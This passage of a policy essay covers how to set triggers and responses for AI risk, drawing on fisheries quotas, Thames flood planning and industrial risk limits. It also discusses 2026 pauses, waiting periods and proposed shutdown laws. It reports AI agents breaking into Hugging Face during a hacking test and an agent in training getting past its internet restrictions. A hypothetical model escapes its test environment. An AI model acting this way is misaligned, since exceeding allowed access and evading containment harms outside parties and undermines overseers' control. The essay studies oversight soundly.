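The bigger problem is that a cap is only loosely related to the harm. It slows safe and dangerous research equally. The AI Futures Project also admits that most of the extra time from a constant percentage comes while models are still relatively weak, when the time is less valuable. And a constant percentage allows more research compute as the total grows. If the rule cut a company's research compute from 50 to 10 per cent of its total, and the total doubled every seven months (the rate that CNAS gave in 2024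 for the compute used to train large models), the company would be back to its original amount of research compute in about 16 months. It would still be well behind where it would have been without the rule, but regulators would need to keep lowering the percentage to hold research at the same level.

Opponents fear that caps would hand China the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and that restrictions on compute would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the one before, so a large cut in compute sets developers back less than one might expect. This also weakens the case for caps. If each step takes twice as much compute as the last, cutting a company's research compute to a fifth sets it back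 by only about 2.3 steps.

For now, the AI Futures Project seems to have the better argument about what should trigger the response. A regulator can enforce a cap before anyone knows how to measure safety, whereas a safety condition may fail to trigger a response when experts disagree most. Amodei's condition is more useful for deciding when to relax the cap. A developer could regain research compute by showing that its safeguards had improved. Companies would still press for favourable assessments, and a mistaken refusal would delay useful work, but the cap would stay in place if the assessors could not agree.

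## Setting the level of the trigger

Once people have chosen an indicator, they can set the trigger by working backwards from the harm. They start at the level that the indicator must not pass, then subtract one margin for the lead time of the response and another for errors in measurement. In the earlier example of the lead workshop, exposure rises by 12 micrograms while the new ventilation is being installed, so the manager has to order it by the time exposure reaches 38. Since a measurement may be 20 per cent too low, a true exposure of 38 could read as about 30, and the trigger should be a reading of 30. (OSHA's action level is also 30, but this is a coincidence, because the rate of increase and the installation time are imaginary.)

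### The fisheries rule

Fisheries scientists use this method with explicit numbers. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on catches in the North Atlantic, uses as its main indicator the spawning stock, the total weight of fish old enough to breed. ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) defines the limit as the stock size below which there is a high risk that fewer young fish will join the stock.

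Scientists can only estimate how many fish are in the sea, so ICES adds a safety margin to the limit. Magnusson's *Bpa from Blim*, a manual page for software that does the calculation, gives the formula:

precautionary level = limit × exp(1.645 × σ)

Here σ (sigma) is the standard error of the estimate on a logarithmic scale. A σ of 0.2 means that estimates are typically wrong by about 20 per cent. The figure 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, in which an error has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 1.645 standard errors in a given direction.

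If the limit is 100,000 tonnes and σ is 0.2, the precautionary level is 100,000 × 1.39, or about 139,000 tonnes. When the estimate is at that level, scientists can be 95 per cent sure that the true stock is above the limit. With a σ of 0.1 the level would be 118,000 tonnes, and with 0.4 it would be 193,000, so better surveys allow a lower trigger.

The trigger is the stock size below which ICES advises less fishing. Officially, it is the low end of the range in which the stock would fluctuate if people fished at the rate that gives the highest long-term catch. But Albertsen, Bartolino and colleagues (2022) report in *Workshop on ICES reference points (WKREF1)* that ICES uses the precautionary level as the trigger for a large majority of stocks.

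People can fish at the normal rate when the stock is above the trigger, but the rate falls in proportion to the stock once it drops below. With the trigger at 139,000 tonnes and the stock at 111,000, the rate is 80 per cent of normal. The catch falls further, to roughly 64 per cent of what it would be at the trigger, because fishers are taking a smaller share of a smaller stock. If that reduction would still leave the stock below the limit, ICES advises a catch low enough to bring it back above the limit by the end of the year, or no catch if the stock would stay below the limit even without fishing.

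This margin is fairly thin. When the estimate is 111,000 tonnes, there is about a 30 per cent chance that the true stock is already below the limit, yet the basic rule cuts the fishing rate by only a fifth. Canada's provisional guidance, which Albertsen and colleagues also describe, is much more cautious. It sets the trigger at twice the limit and reduces the fishing rate in a straight line from there to zero at the limit.

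| Estimated stock (tonnes) | Fishing rate under the ICES rule | Fishing rate under the Canadian guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 100% of normal | 100% of normal |
| 170,000 | 100% | 70% |
| 139,000 | 100% | 39% |
| 111,000 | 80% | 11% |
| 100,000 | 72% at most | 0% |

The table uses the same limit for both systems, which is about right for a typical stock. Canada's limit is 40 per cent of the average stock expected under the best long-term fishing rate, and Albertsen and colleagues calculated that the median ICES limit is 39 per cent of that average. Fishers lose a good deal of catch under the Canadian guidance whenever the stock is between 139,000 and 200,000 tonnes.

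When the ICES trigger equals the precautionary level, it includes a margin for measurement error but none for lead time. A later workshop report, ICES (2022), warns that a stock has little time to respond to the cut in fishing if the trigger is too close to the limit. A third workshop tested alternatives on more than 20 stocks. Its report, *Workshop on the calculation and evaluation of new reference point* (ICES, 2024), recommends including the delay between scientific advice and management when setting the fishing rate. It also found that results were not very sensitive to where the trigger was set.

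### How well the fisheries rule works

That last finding suggests that the normal fishing rate may matter more than the trigger. For example, according to ICES (2025), people have fished blue whiting faster than the recommended rate since 2014, but the stock has been above its trigger since 1997. The trigger has therefore not required a cut since 1997.

Albertsen and colleagues compared the ICES rule with several alternatives in simulations of 68 stocks. When they changed the assumed relationship between the number of adults and the number of young, which scientists seldom know well, the ICES rule gave the lowest long-term catches and the highest risk of falling below the limit. They attribute this to high fishing rates combined with low limits and triggers. The rule did notably better for stocks where ICES had lowered the fishing rate to keep that risk below 5 per cent.

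The 2022 workshop wanted the simulations adapted to individual stocks before ICES made far-reaching changes. This is reasonable because results vary between stocks. In North Sea tests, ICES (2019) found that its own rule was the only strategy to remain precautionary under every set of assumptions for one stock, but that the same rule was not precautionary for whiting.

A more basic problem is that scientists may not know where the limit should be. For herring west of Scotland, ICES shows that three methods give limits of 46,600, 107,000 and 430,770 tonnes. The highest is about nine times the lowest, while the margin for a σ of 0.2 is only 39 per cent. The formula therefore allows for errors in counting fish but not for the much larger uncertainty about how many fish are enough.

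For 32 of 79 fish stocks, scientists had set the limit at the smallest size ever observed for that stock. A limit set this way depends on how heavily people fished in the past, and it may encourage further depletion if the stock is already depleted. It can look prudent because the stock survived at that size. Setting an AI limit at the highest capability that has so far caused no disaster would be a similar mistake.

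The margins also assume that people will carry out the response. Norway's Institute of Marine Research (2025) reports that the north-east Arctic cod stock had fallen below its precautionary level, but that the 2025 quota was still higher than scientists had advised. A regulator who expects this could set the trigger earlier, though fishers might then press for even larger exceptions.

### Lead time on the Thames

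Flood planners can measure sea level quite accurately, but their response takes decades. The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, first published in 2012, covers the defences of London and the land downstream. Its current timetable requires an improved or new Thames Barrier to be working by 2070. The government has to choose the design by 2040 to leave 30 years for detailed design, legal consent, funding and construction.

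Marjolijn Haasnoot and co-authors developed a general method for such plans in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its objective, use several scenarios to estimate when those conditions might arrive, and map which measures could follow which. The latest date for a decision is the date the current measure would fail minus the time needed to put the next one in place.

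Suppose a barrier can cope with another 60 centimetres of sea-level rise and takes 30 years to replace (the numbers are invented). If the sea rises by 6 millimetres a year, the barrier will last 100 years, so the decision to replace it is due in year 70, after 42 centimetres of rise. At 12 millimetres a year, the barrier will last only 50 years, so the decision is due in year 20, after 24 centimetres. If the government kept the trigger at 42 centimetres at the faster rate, it would have 15 years left for a 30-year project. Planners therefore have to watch the rate of rise as well as the height of the sea.

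Smaller measures can delay the decision. If raising the river walls would let the system cope with another 12 centimetres, the decision could wait ten years longer at the faster rate. By then the government would know more about the climate and might avoid building a barrier of the wrong size. But this works only if the walls can be ready in time, so they need their own trigger.

### An illustrative calculation for AI

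AI developers face both uncertain measurements and a response that takes time, and the capability they are measuring grows by multiplication. If a capability doubles every T months, a safeguard takes L months to build, and the measurement error on the logarithmic scale is σ, then

trigger = dangerous level × 2^(−L/T) × exp(−1.645σ).

The second term on the right is the margin for lead time and the third is the margin for measurement error. Suppose, for illustration, that the capability doubles every four months and the safeguard takes six months to build. The capability will grow by a factor of 2.83 during the work, so the developer must start building when it reaches 1/2.83, or 35 per cent, of the dangerous level. If σ is 0.3, the margin for measurement error multiplies this by 0.61, which lowers the trigger to about 22 per cent.

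Suppose a system becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 100 hours. The developer should start building the safeguard when tests show that the system can complete 22-hour tasks. METR's tasks could only measure up to about 16 hours, so this developer would also need a test with longer tasks.

| Change to the example | Trigger, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|
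| None (doubling in 4 months, safeguard in 6, σ of 0.3) | 22% |
| Safeguard takes 3 months | 36% |
| Safeguard takes 12 months | 8% |
| Capability doubles every 2 months | 8% |
| Capability doubles every 8 months | 36% |
| σ is 0.1 | 30% |
| σ is 0.6 | 13% |

Halving the construction time has the same effect as halving the speed of progress, and a developer has much more control over construction time. If it built the safeguard in advance and needed only two weeks to switch it on, the trigger for activation could be as high as 56 per cent. Building the safeguard would still need an earlier trigger, but users would not have to put up with it until later.

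Lead time includes delays in testing and decision-making as well as construction. A developer that tests its models every three months may discover that a model has passed the trigger almost three months late. Adding these three months to the six months of construction lowers the trigger from 22 to 13 per cent. Time spent arguing about the result lowers it further.

The margin for error has a fairly small drawback here. If the measurement is exactly right, a capability at 22 per cent of the dangerous level will take nearly nine months to reach that level, so the safeguard will be ready almost three months early. That may matter little if the safeguard is a filter on dangerous requests, but it is more serious if the response is to stop selling the model.

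The assumed speed of progress can be wrong too. If the capability doubles every three months instead of four, it will quadruple while the developer builds the safeguard. It would reach 141 per cent of the dangerous level if it started from 35 per cent, and 86 per cent if it started from 22 per cent. Even in the second case, the faster growth would have used up most of the margin for measurement error, leaving little to cover errors in the test.

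The margin also does not cover errors that all go in the same direction. If four independent tests each have a σ of 0.3, their average has a σ of 0.15. But if testers are poor at getting the best performance out of a model, all four tests will read too low, and averaging will not correct the error.

### Jumps and unknown danger levels

The calculation assumes steady growth, which gives the developer time to notice that the trigger has gone off. But new models arrive one at a time, and capability can jump between them. If a developer's current model is at 20 per cent of the dangerous level and its next is six times as capable, the trigger at 22 per cent will go off only when the new model is at 120 per cent. To guard against this, the developer needs safeguards ready before it trains any model that might make such a jump. It would therefore have to know how large a jump could be at most, and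 Pachocki's admission that nobody could have predicted past jumps from loss gives little reason to think that anyone does.

The formula also does not suit the scoring scales of many tests. A model that answers 80 per cent of biology questions correctly is not twice as dangerous as one that answers 40 per cent, and a trigger at 22 per cent of the dangerous score might be lower than the score from random guessing. For such tests, it is safer to work with dates, as on the Thames, by estimating how soon a model might be dangerous and how long the safeguard will take.

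The largest difficulty is that nobody knows the dangerous level. If experts' estimates of it range from 50 to 500 hours, the trigger could be anywhere from 11 to 108 hours. But a capability that doubles every four months grows tenfold in about 13 months, so people who disagree by a factor of ten about the dangerous level may differ by only about a year on when to act.

A developer can partly address this with several triggers. It could start cheap, reversible measures near the low end of the range and expensive ones later, as the break-even rule suggests. But if the low estimate is right, safeguards tied to the higher trigger will come too late.

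### Tolerable levels of risk

Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from a tolerable level of risk, which is one way to decide where the dangerous level should be. Older industries have defined levels of tolerable risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests two main boundaries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It regards a risk above the upper boundary as unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in unusual circumstances, and a risk below the lower one as broadly acceptable. Between the two, whoever creates the risk must reduce it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

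In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan give comparable figures for nuclear reactors. The French limit on reactor failure is ten times stricter than the American one, a reminder that the level is partly a political choice.

| Risk | Highest tolerable level |
|---|---|
| Death of a worker (HSE) | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Death of a member of the public (HSE) | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| One accident that kills 50 people or more (HSE) | 1 in 5,000 a year |
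| Damage to a reactor core (United States) | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Large release of radioactivity (United States) | 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year |

If the world had 400 reactors, all exactly at the American limits, a core would be damaged about every 25 years on average, but a large release would occur only once in 2,500 years. Experience can test the first figure to some extent, but regulators have to rely on calculations for the second.

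The HSE's range for the public runs from 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in a million, a factor of 100. If an estimate of AI risk could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true risk of a model estimated at 1 in 100,000 could fall anywhere in that range, from unacceptable to hardly worth worrying about. AI risk estimates are not yet good enough to decide individual cases against limits like these.

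They may still be good enough to show that a proposed limit is far above established limits. The AI Futures Project's example limit of 1 per cent a month for each company would expose each member of the public to more than 1,000 times the HSE's maximum risk, if the catastrophe killed everyone.

### Numbers proposed for AI

Few of the numbers in AI policy are limits on probability. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Koessler and colleagues point out that the promise allowed companies to base these thresholds on capabilities instead of estimates of risk, and that companies did not seem to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Koessler and colleagues leave the numbers blank themselves, because someone must first decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how to handle uncertainty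 about both, and how much the cost of safeguards should count.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But it describes the necessary probability only as "foreseeable and material". The HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 people could supply a number. With 50 would-be attackers a year, that limit would allow a model to raise each attacker's chance of success by 4 in a million, a fifth of what the limit of 1 in 1,000 allowed in the earlier example.

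The HSE's figure comes from industrial accidents, and it isn't obvious that it should apply to AI. If the tolerable probability fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an event that killed 5 million people would be 1 in 500 million a year. No method of estimating AI risk is nearly that precise.

Experts have not agreed on a better basis. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) questioned 166 experts in autumn 2024. Participants generally agreed that thresholds should be justified and should allow for uncertainty, but not on what should justify a specific threshold. They also agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk were lacking, and that companies might underestimate risks to stay below a threshold. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable, since it never asked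 directly whether they are appropriate.

One way to allow for uncertainty is to adapt the fisheries formula. If estimates of risk could be too low by a factor of ten at 95 per cent confidence, a developer would have to show an estimated risk no higher than a tenth of the limit. For a factor of 100, the maximum would be a hundredth. Developers would then have a reason to pay for better estimates, because halving the error factor would help them meet the limit as much as halving the risk. They would also have a reason to understate the error, so someone else should estimate it.

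## Fixing the response and who can order it

When a model reaches a trigger, its developer knows fairly well what a pause would cost, and the cost begins at once. The harm is uncertain, may be months away, and would fall largely on other people. Suppose a pause costs the developer 1 billion and would avert half of a 200 billion loss. The pause is worthwhile for society if the chance of that loss is above 1 per cent. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, and if this one would bear only 10 billion of the loss, the pause is worthwhile for the company only if the chance is above 20 per cent. At 5 per cent, society would benefit from the pause but the company would not, and its managers will find it easy to delay by asking for another test.

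People can reduce this problem by agreeing on the response before anyone knows whose model will reach the trigger or how much it will be earning. They need to settle what stops, who gives the order, how long the stop lasts and what would end it. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses certain research whenever its model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are told of the failure and pause related work. They all resume only after studying the capability, putting precautions in place and reaching certain safety thresholds. Because rivals pause too, a developer loses less by disclosing that its model failed.

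Companies still worry about rivals. Fortune (2026) described two leading developers as competing to appear most attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers leave. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if necessary.

### A ladder of responses

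The possible responses run from cheap, reversible steps to expensive ones:

1. *Closer testing* means harder and more frequent tests, preferably with outside evaluators.
2. *Tighter security* protects the model's weights from theft and limits what the model can reach inside the company.
3. *Restricted release* means offering the model only to vetted customers, or with some functions switched off.
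4. *A waiting period* bars the company from using a new model for some purpose, such as developing its successor, for a fixed time.
5. *A halt to training* stops work on the model itself.

A developer can use the break-even rule to match each step to the strength of the evidence, if it counts only the step's extra cost and the extra loss the step would avert. The table applies the rule to a possible loss of 200 billion, with invented costs and effects.

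| Step added | Extra cost (billions) | Extra share of the loss averted | Worth adding if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer testing | 0.01 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Tighter security | 0.1 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Restricted release | 1 | 25% | 2% |
| Waiting period | 2 | 10% | 10% |
| Halt to training | 12 | 30% | 20% |

At a probability of 5 per cent, the developer should take the first three steps. At 15 per cent, it should add the waiting period but keep training. Taking all five steps would then be worth 8.9 billion after costs, much better than doing nothing, but taking only the first four would be worth 11.9 billion. Comparing a halt only with inaction is therefore not enough to justify it.

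Developers can't always follow the steps in order, because each one works only against certain dangers. Restricting release, for example, doesn't stop a model from attacking other computers while its developer is still testing it. A developer may also have to skip steps if it has too little time to try them one by one. And where society has drawn a fixed line, the developer has to take whatever steps will keep it from crossing it, even if they fail the break-even test.

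### What companies did in 2026

Several of OpenAI's responses came after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a July test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned training run. In September, an agent in training got past its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the same pause to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer.

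OpenAI also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The company lost the revenue it would have earned from the release, but outsiders can only guess how much.

Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. This is its best-known delay, and it did not follow an incident. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The newsletter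 Tech Trenches adds that the start moved from November to January, and quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

Using the AI Futures Project's model, Lifland estimates that the six-week delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay, and a run that starts later can presumably use better methods. If this is right, Anthropic lost less of its lead than Amodei implies. The delay could still have been worthwhile, because its purpose was to finish the security and alignment work first, which has value even if the next model arrives at almost the same time.

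As an experiment, Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. It may use the model for safety, security and alignment work straight away. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept this rule throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

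### Checking a pause from outside

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot verify either measure. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and Anthropic decides for itself when the security work is good enough. Amodei suggests in his essay that an evaluator could judge which research counts as safety work, but he does not propose that anyone check the 14 days or publish a record of the jobs that used the new model.

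The newsletter accepts that Anthropic delayed pretraining. The company told investors in October, in its stock market listing document, that the delay lasted more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. But the statement doesn't show what the company achieved during the delay.

Anthropic could deal with much of the objection fairly easily. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as an employee. If it gave them the planned start date and the conditions for going ahead, they could later report whether it had kept to both. For the 14-day rule, they could check the computer logs for jobs that used the new model. They would still have to judge borderline research, since a better way of finding a model's mistakes may also make the next model more capable.

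### A waiting period in law

Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait. Under the proposal, as Lifland quotes it, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models, and an agency could extend that period substantially. The aim is to prevent models from building their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

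The delay depends on how much the new model would have sped up research. If research goes twice as fast with the new model as with the old one, a company that has to use the old one for 75 days does only the work it could have done in 37.5, so it falls 37.5 days behind. If the new model makes research only 10 per cent faster, the company falls about 7 days behind. The rule therefore causes little delay while AI adds little to research, and more when each new model adds a lot.

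METR provided some outside evidence on the size of this effect after working inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Tech Trenches, it found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to the company's own use of AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also covers all of Anthropic's AI tools, whereas a waiting period would withhold only the newest.

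Lifland's group predicts that a wait of 60 to 90 days would cause a delay of about two months for a system that can fully automate AI research, and about three and a half to five months for one that can do nearly all white-collar work. Both figures are medians of wide distributions from the group's own model of AI progress, and they rest on two generous assumptions.

Amodei published the proposal on 30 November 2026 without bill text or a sponsor, so it is doubtful that the rule will take effect in January 2027. His wording applies the wait only to models that are significantly more capable, not to every incremental improvement. A company that made ten successive improvements of 5 per cent would end up with a model 63 per cent better, and might never have to wait. Legislators could prevent this by measuring each model against the last one that completed a waiting period.

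A two-month waiting period would help if a safeguard were nearly ready, but it would cover only a third of the time needed to build one that takes six months. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

### Who can stop a model

The US government has already stopped AI models without a law designed for the purpose. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the White House was concerned about cybersecurity and used export-control law to order Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic cut off all its users to avoid breaking the order. Access stopped on 12 June 2026 and returned on 1 July, a day after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News'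 *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The government acted quickly, but Americans also lost access for 19 days, even though the order covered only foreign users.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it for refusing. The company makes the first decision. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice promise to identify, assess and mitigate severe risks, and to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable before they proceed.

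California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, leave more to the developer. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* lists the Californian bill's main duties, including publishing safety policies and risk analyses, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. The state can fine companies that break the rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that an early federal draft largely shared the state laws' definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk. Neither state law gives officials a special power to suspend a model, but state courts have general powers to stop dangerous conduct. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked for a court order against further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist.

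Two federal proposals would create a power to stop models. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed in July, would give it to the Secretary of Commerce. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out the procedure. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding. Each order must state what would end it. The developer can demand a rapid hearing, at which the Secretary bears the burden of proof, and can then go to court. Violations can cost up to $10 million a day.

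The other proposal is a draft that Anthropic shared with congressional offices and that became public in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the company confirmed the draft. Under it, the Commerce Department is the only federal agency that may act, and it must ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The model must pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

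thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, who read the full draft and found further obstacles. He says the department would have to show that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the court would not have to defer to the department's judgement. The court would also have to consider the harm to the developer. States apparently could not suspend models themselves.

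Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He said the company wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, took its threshold from California law, and would reconsider the threshold and the limits on states. The worry about abuse is reasonable. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but notes that a president who disliked a company could misuse an emergency shutdown power. The Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon a few months before the June order.

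The threshold is harder to defend because, like SB 53's, it barely specifies how probable the damage must be. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage would not meet the threshold. At a probability of 50 per cent, the expected loss would be $450 million. A 2 per cent chance of losing $1.1 billion could qualify if a judge considered it foreseeable and imminent, although the expected loss is only $22 million.

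The draft's list of dangers also leaves out AI-accelerated AI development, which Anthropic had named in June. Quartz (2026) reported that the company's earlier framework covered it along with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Amodei's waiting period is meant to address this danger, so the power to block models would not directly support the waiting period.

### When developers have to report an incident

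A government can use these powers only if it hears about the danger. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that the EU's AI Act and SB 53 mostly require incidents to be reported to authorities only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer may know that someone has stolen the weights but never learn what the thief did with them.

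Other fields require reports earlier. Under World Health Organization rules, countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues propose the same approach for stolen weights, loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. They also want authorities to combine small incidents that have the same cause, as EU rules for financial companies already require. When they tried their eight criteria on ten incidents, the criteria caught a large set of abusive fake images that might each have seemed minor. But the criteria excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, so earlier reporting rules can still miss serious cases.

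The FRONTIER Act goes further than SB 53. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the Act's four kinds of critical incident, including any loss of control, require no harm. But the government could order a halt only when a catastrophic risk was imminent. Anthropic's draft has a similar gap. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the Hugging Face attack would not have met the draft's threshold. He seems right about the power to block a model, but Cimino says the draft does require a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

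### One model under five schemes

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in January. During testing, the model left its test environment and entered another company's server, but damaged nothing. An independent evaluator finds that it can also do most of the work of shutting down a regional power grid. The evaluator estimates a 5 per cent chance that attackers will work out the rest by October and cause $3 billion in damage. The grid's operators need six months to fix the weakness.

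| Scheme | Does the developer have to report the break-in? | Who could stop the model in January? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not, because it caused no harm | The European Commission, if it finds the risk serious enough |
| SB 53 | Probably only if the model deceived its developer | The developer, or a court using its general powers |
| RAISE Act | Probably as in California | The developer, or a court using its general powers |
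| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if it counts as loss of control | The Secretary of Commerce, if the risk counts as imminent |
| Anthropic's draft | Yes | A federal judge, but probably not while the attack is nine months away |

How the two federal proposals apply depends on what "imminent" means. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this could cover the model in January, because the 5 per cent risk is already present even though the attack would come later. A court might instead decide that "imminent" must add something to the requirement that a risk be foreseeable, and so require the harm itself to be close.

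A test that requires the harm to be close can conflict with the lead time for a repair. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, so a judge might see no reason to act before September. But if the purpose of the order is to protect the grid during the repair, the repair has to begin by April. An order in September could still prevent the attack, but the model would have to stay offline until the following March while the operators finished the repair.

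Legal procedure also takes time. Both proposals give evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Suppose the department then needs ten days to show that nothing else would work, and the judge needs another week. The order would come after 20 days. If the signs of an attack became clear only two weeks beforehand, the order would come six days after the attack.

The conflict is worst when a developer publishes a model's weights. Nobody can recall them afterwards, so officials have to act before publication, when the harm may still be months away. A strict imminence test would prevent officials from acting at the only time an order could work.

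Legislators could avoid this by letting officials act once further delay would leave too little time for protection to work. That point is April for the grid and the day before publication for open weights. Officials would have weaker evidence and cause more false alarms, so their orders should be short-lived and easy to challenge. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order, with a hearing soon afterwards, fits this test better than a court case that has to finish before anything stops.

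## Judging whether a trigger has been reached

Suppose a developer must add a safeguard once its model can complete 20 per cent of dangerous tasks of a certain kind, and testers try the model on 100 such tasks. If the model's true success rate is 20 per cent, its score will vary by chance, falling between about 12 and 28 in 95 per cent of tests. A score of 18 could therefore come from a model on either side of the trigger.

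### The burden of proof

The developer could follow either of two rules. The first requires the safeguard only if tests show that the model has reached the level, which here takes a score above 28. The second requires the safeguard unless tests show that the model has not reached the level, which here takes a score below 12. A score of 18, like any score from 12 to 28, therefore requires the safeguard only under the second rule. If the testers use 400 tasks, this range narrows to 16 to 24. If they run no tests, the first rule never requires the safeguard and the second always does.

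The choice of rule also affects a developer's incentive to test well. Under the first rule, a developer that would rather not act benefits from a small or clumsy test, because weak evidence lets it carry on. Under the second rule, the same developer has a reason to pay for a better test, because only good evidence can release it from the safeguard.

Judged by break-even probabilities, the second rule suits cheap safeguards that are easy to remove, but it would seldom justify a halt to training.

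### Two precautionary decisions

Anthropic wrote the second rule into its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company explained in 2025 that it must apply a higher standard of safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, or if it has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. In May of that year, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a standard designed to withstand sophisticated attackers other than states, although it had not determined whether the model needed that standard.

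Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes the tests behind the decision, which included trials of how much the model helped people trying to acquire biological weapons, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from it, virology tasks, and a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. The company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of help that ASL-3 guards against. Kaplan said the model had advised novices more effectively than earlier models had. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the lower standard, so the rule did distinguish between models. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Opus 4 might turn out to belong under the lower standard too.

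OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as "High" in biology, which means able to meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI conceded in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it had no definitive evidence of this, and it used almost the same wording about GPT-5. Fortune (2025) quoted a member of OpenAI's staff who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without the safeguards.

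NTI's *Risky Business* praised the rating as the kind of precaution that new technologies need. But ailabwatch's *ChatGPT Agent* pointed out that the system performed much like earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI had not rated o3 High, so the new rating seems to reflect a change in how the company interpreted the evidence more than a change in the evidence itself. If the system's scores justified safeguards in July, o3's scores probably did too.

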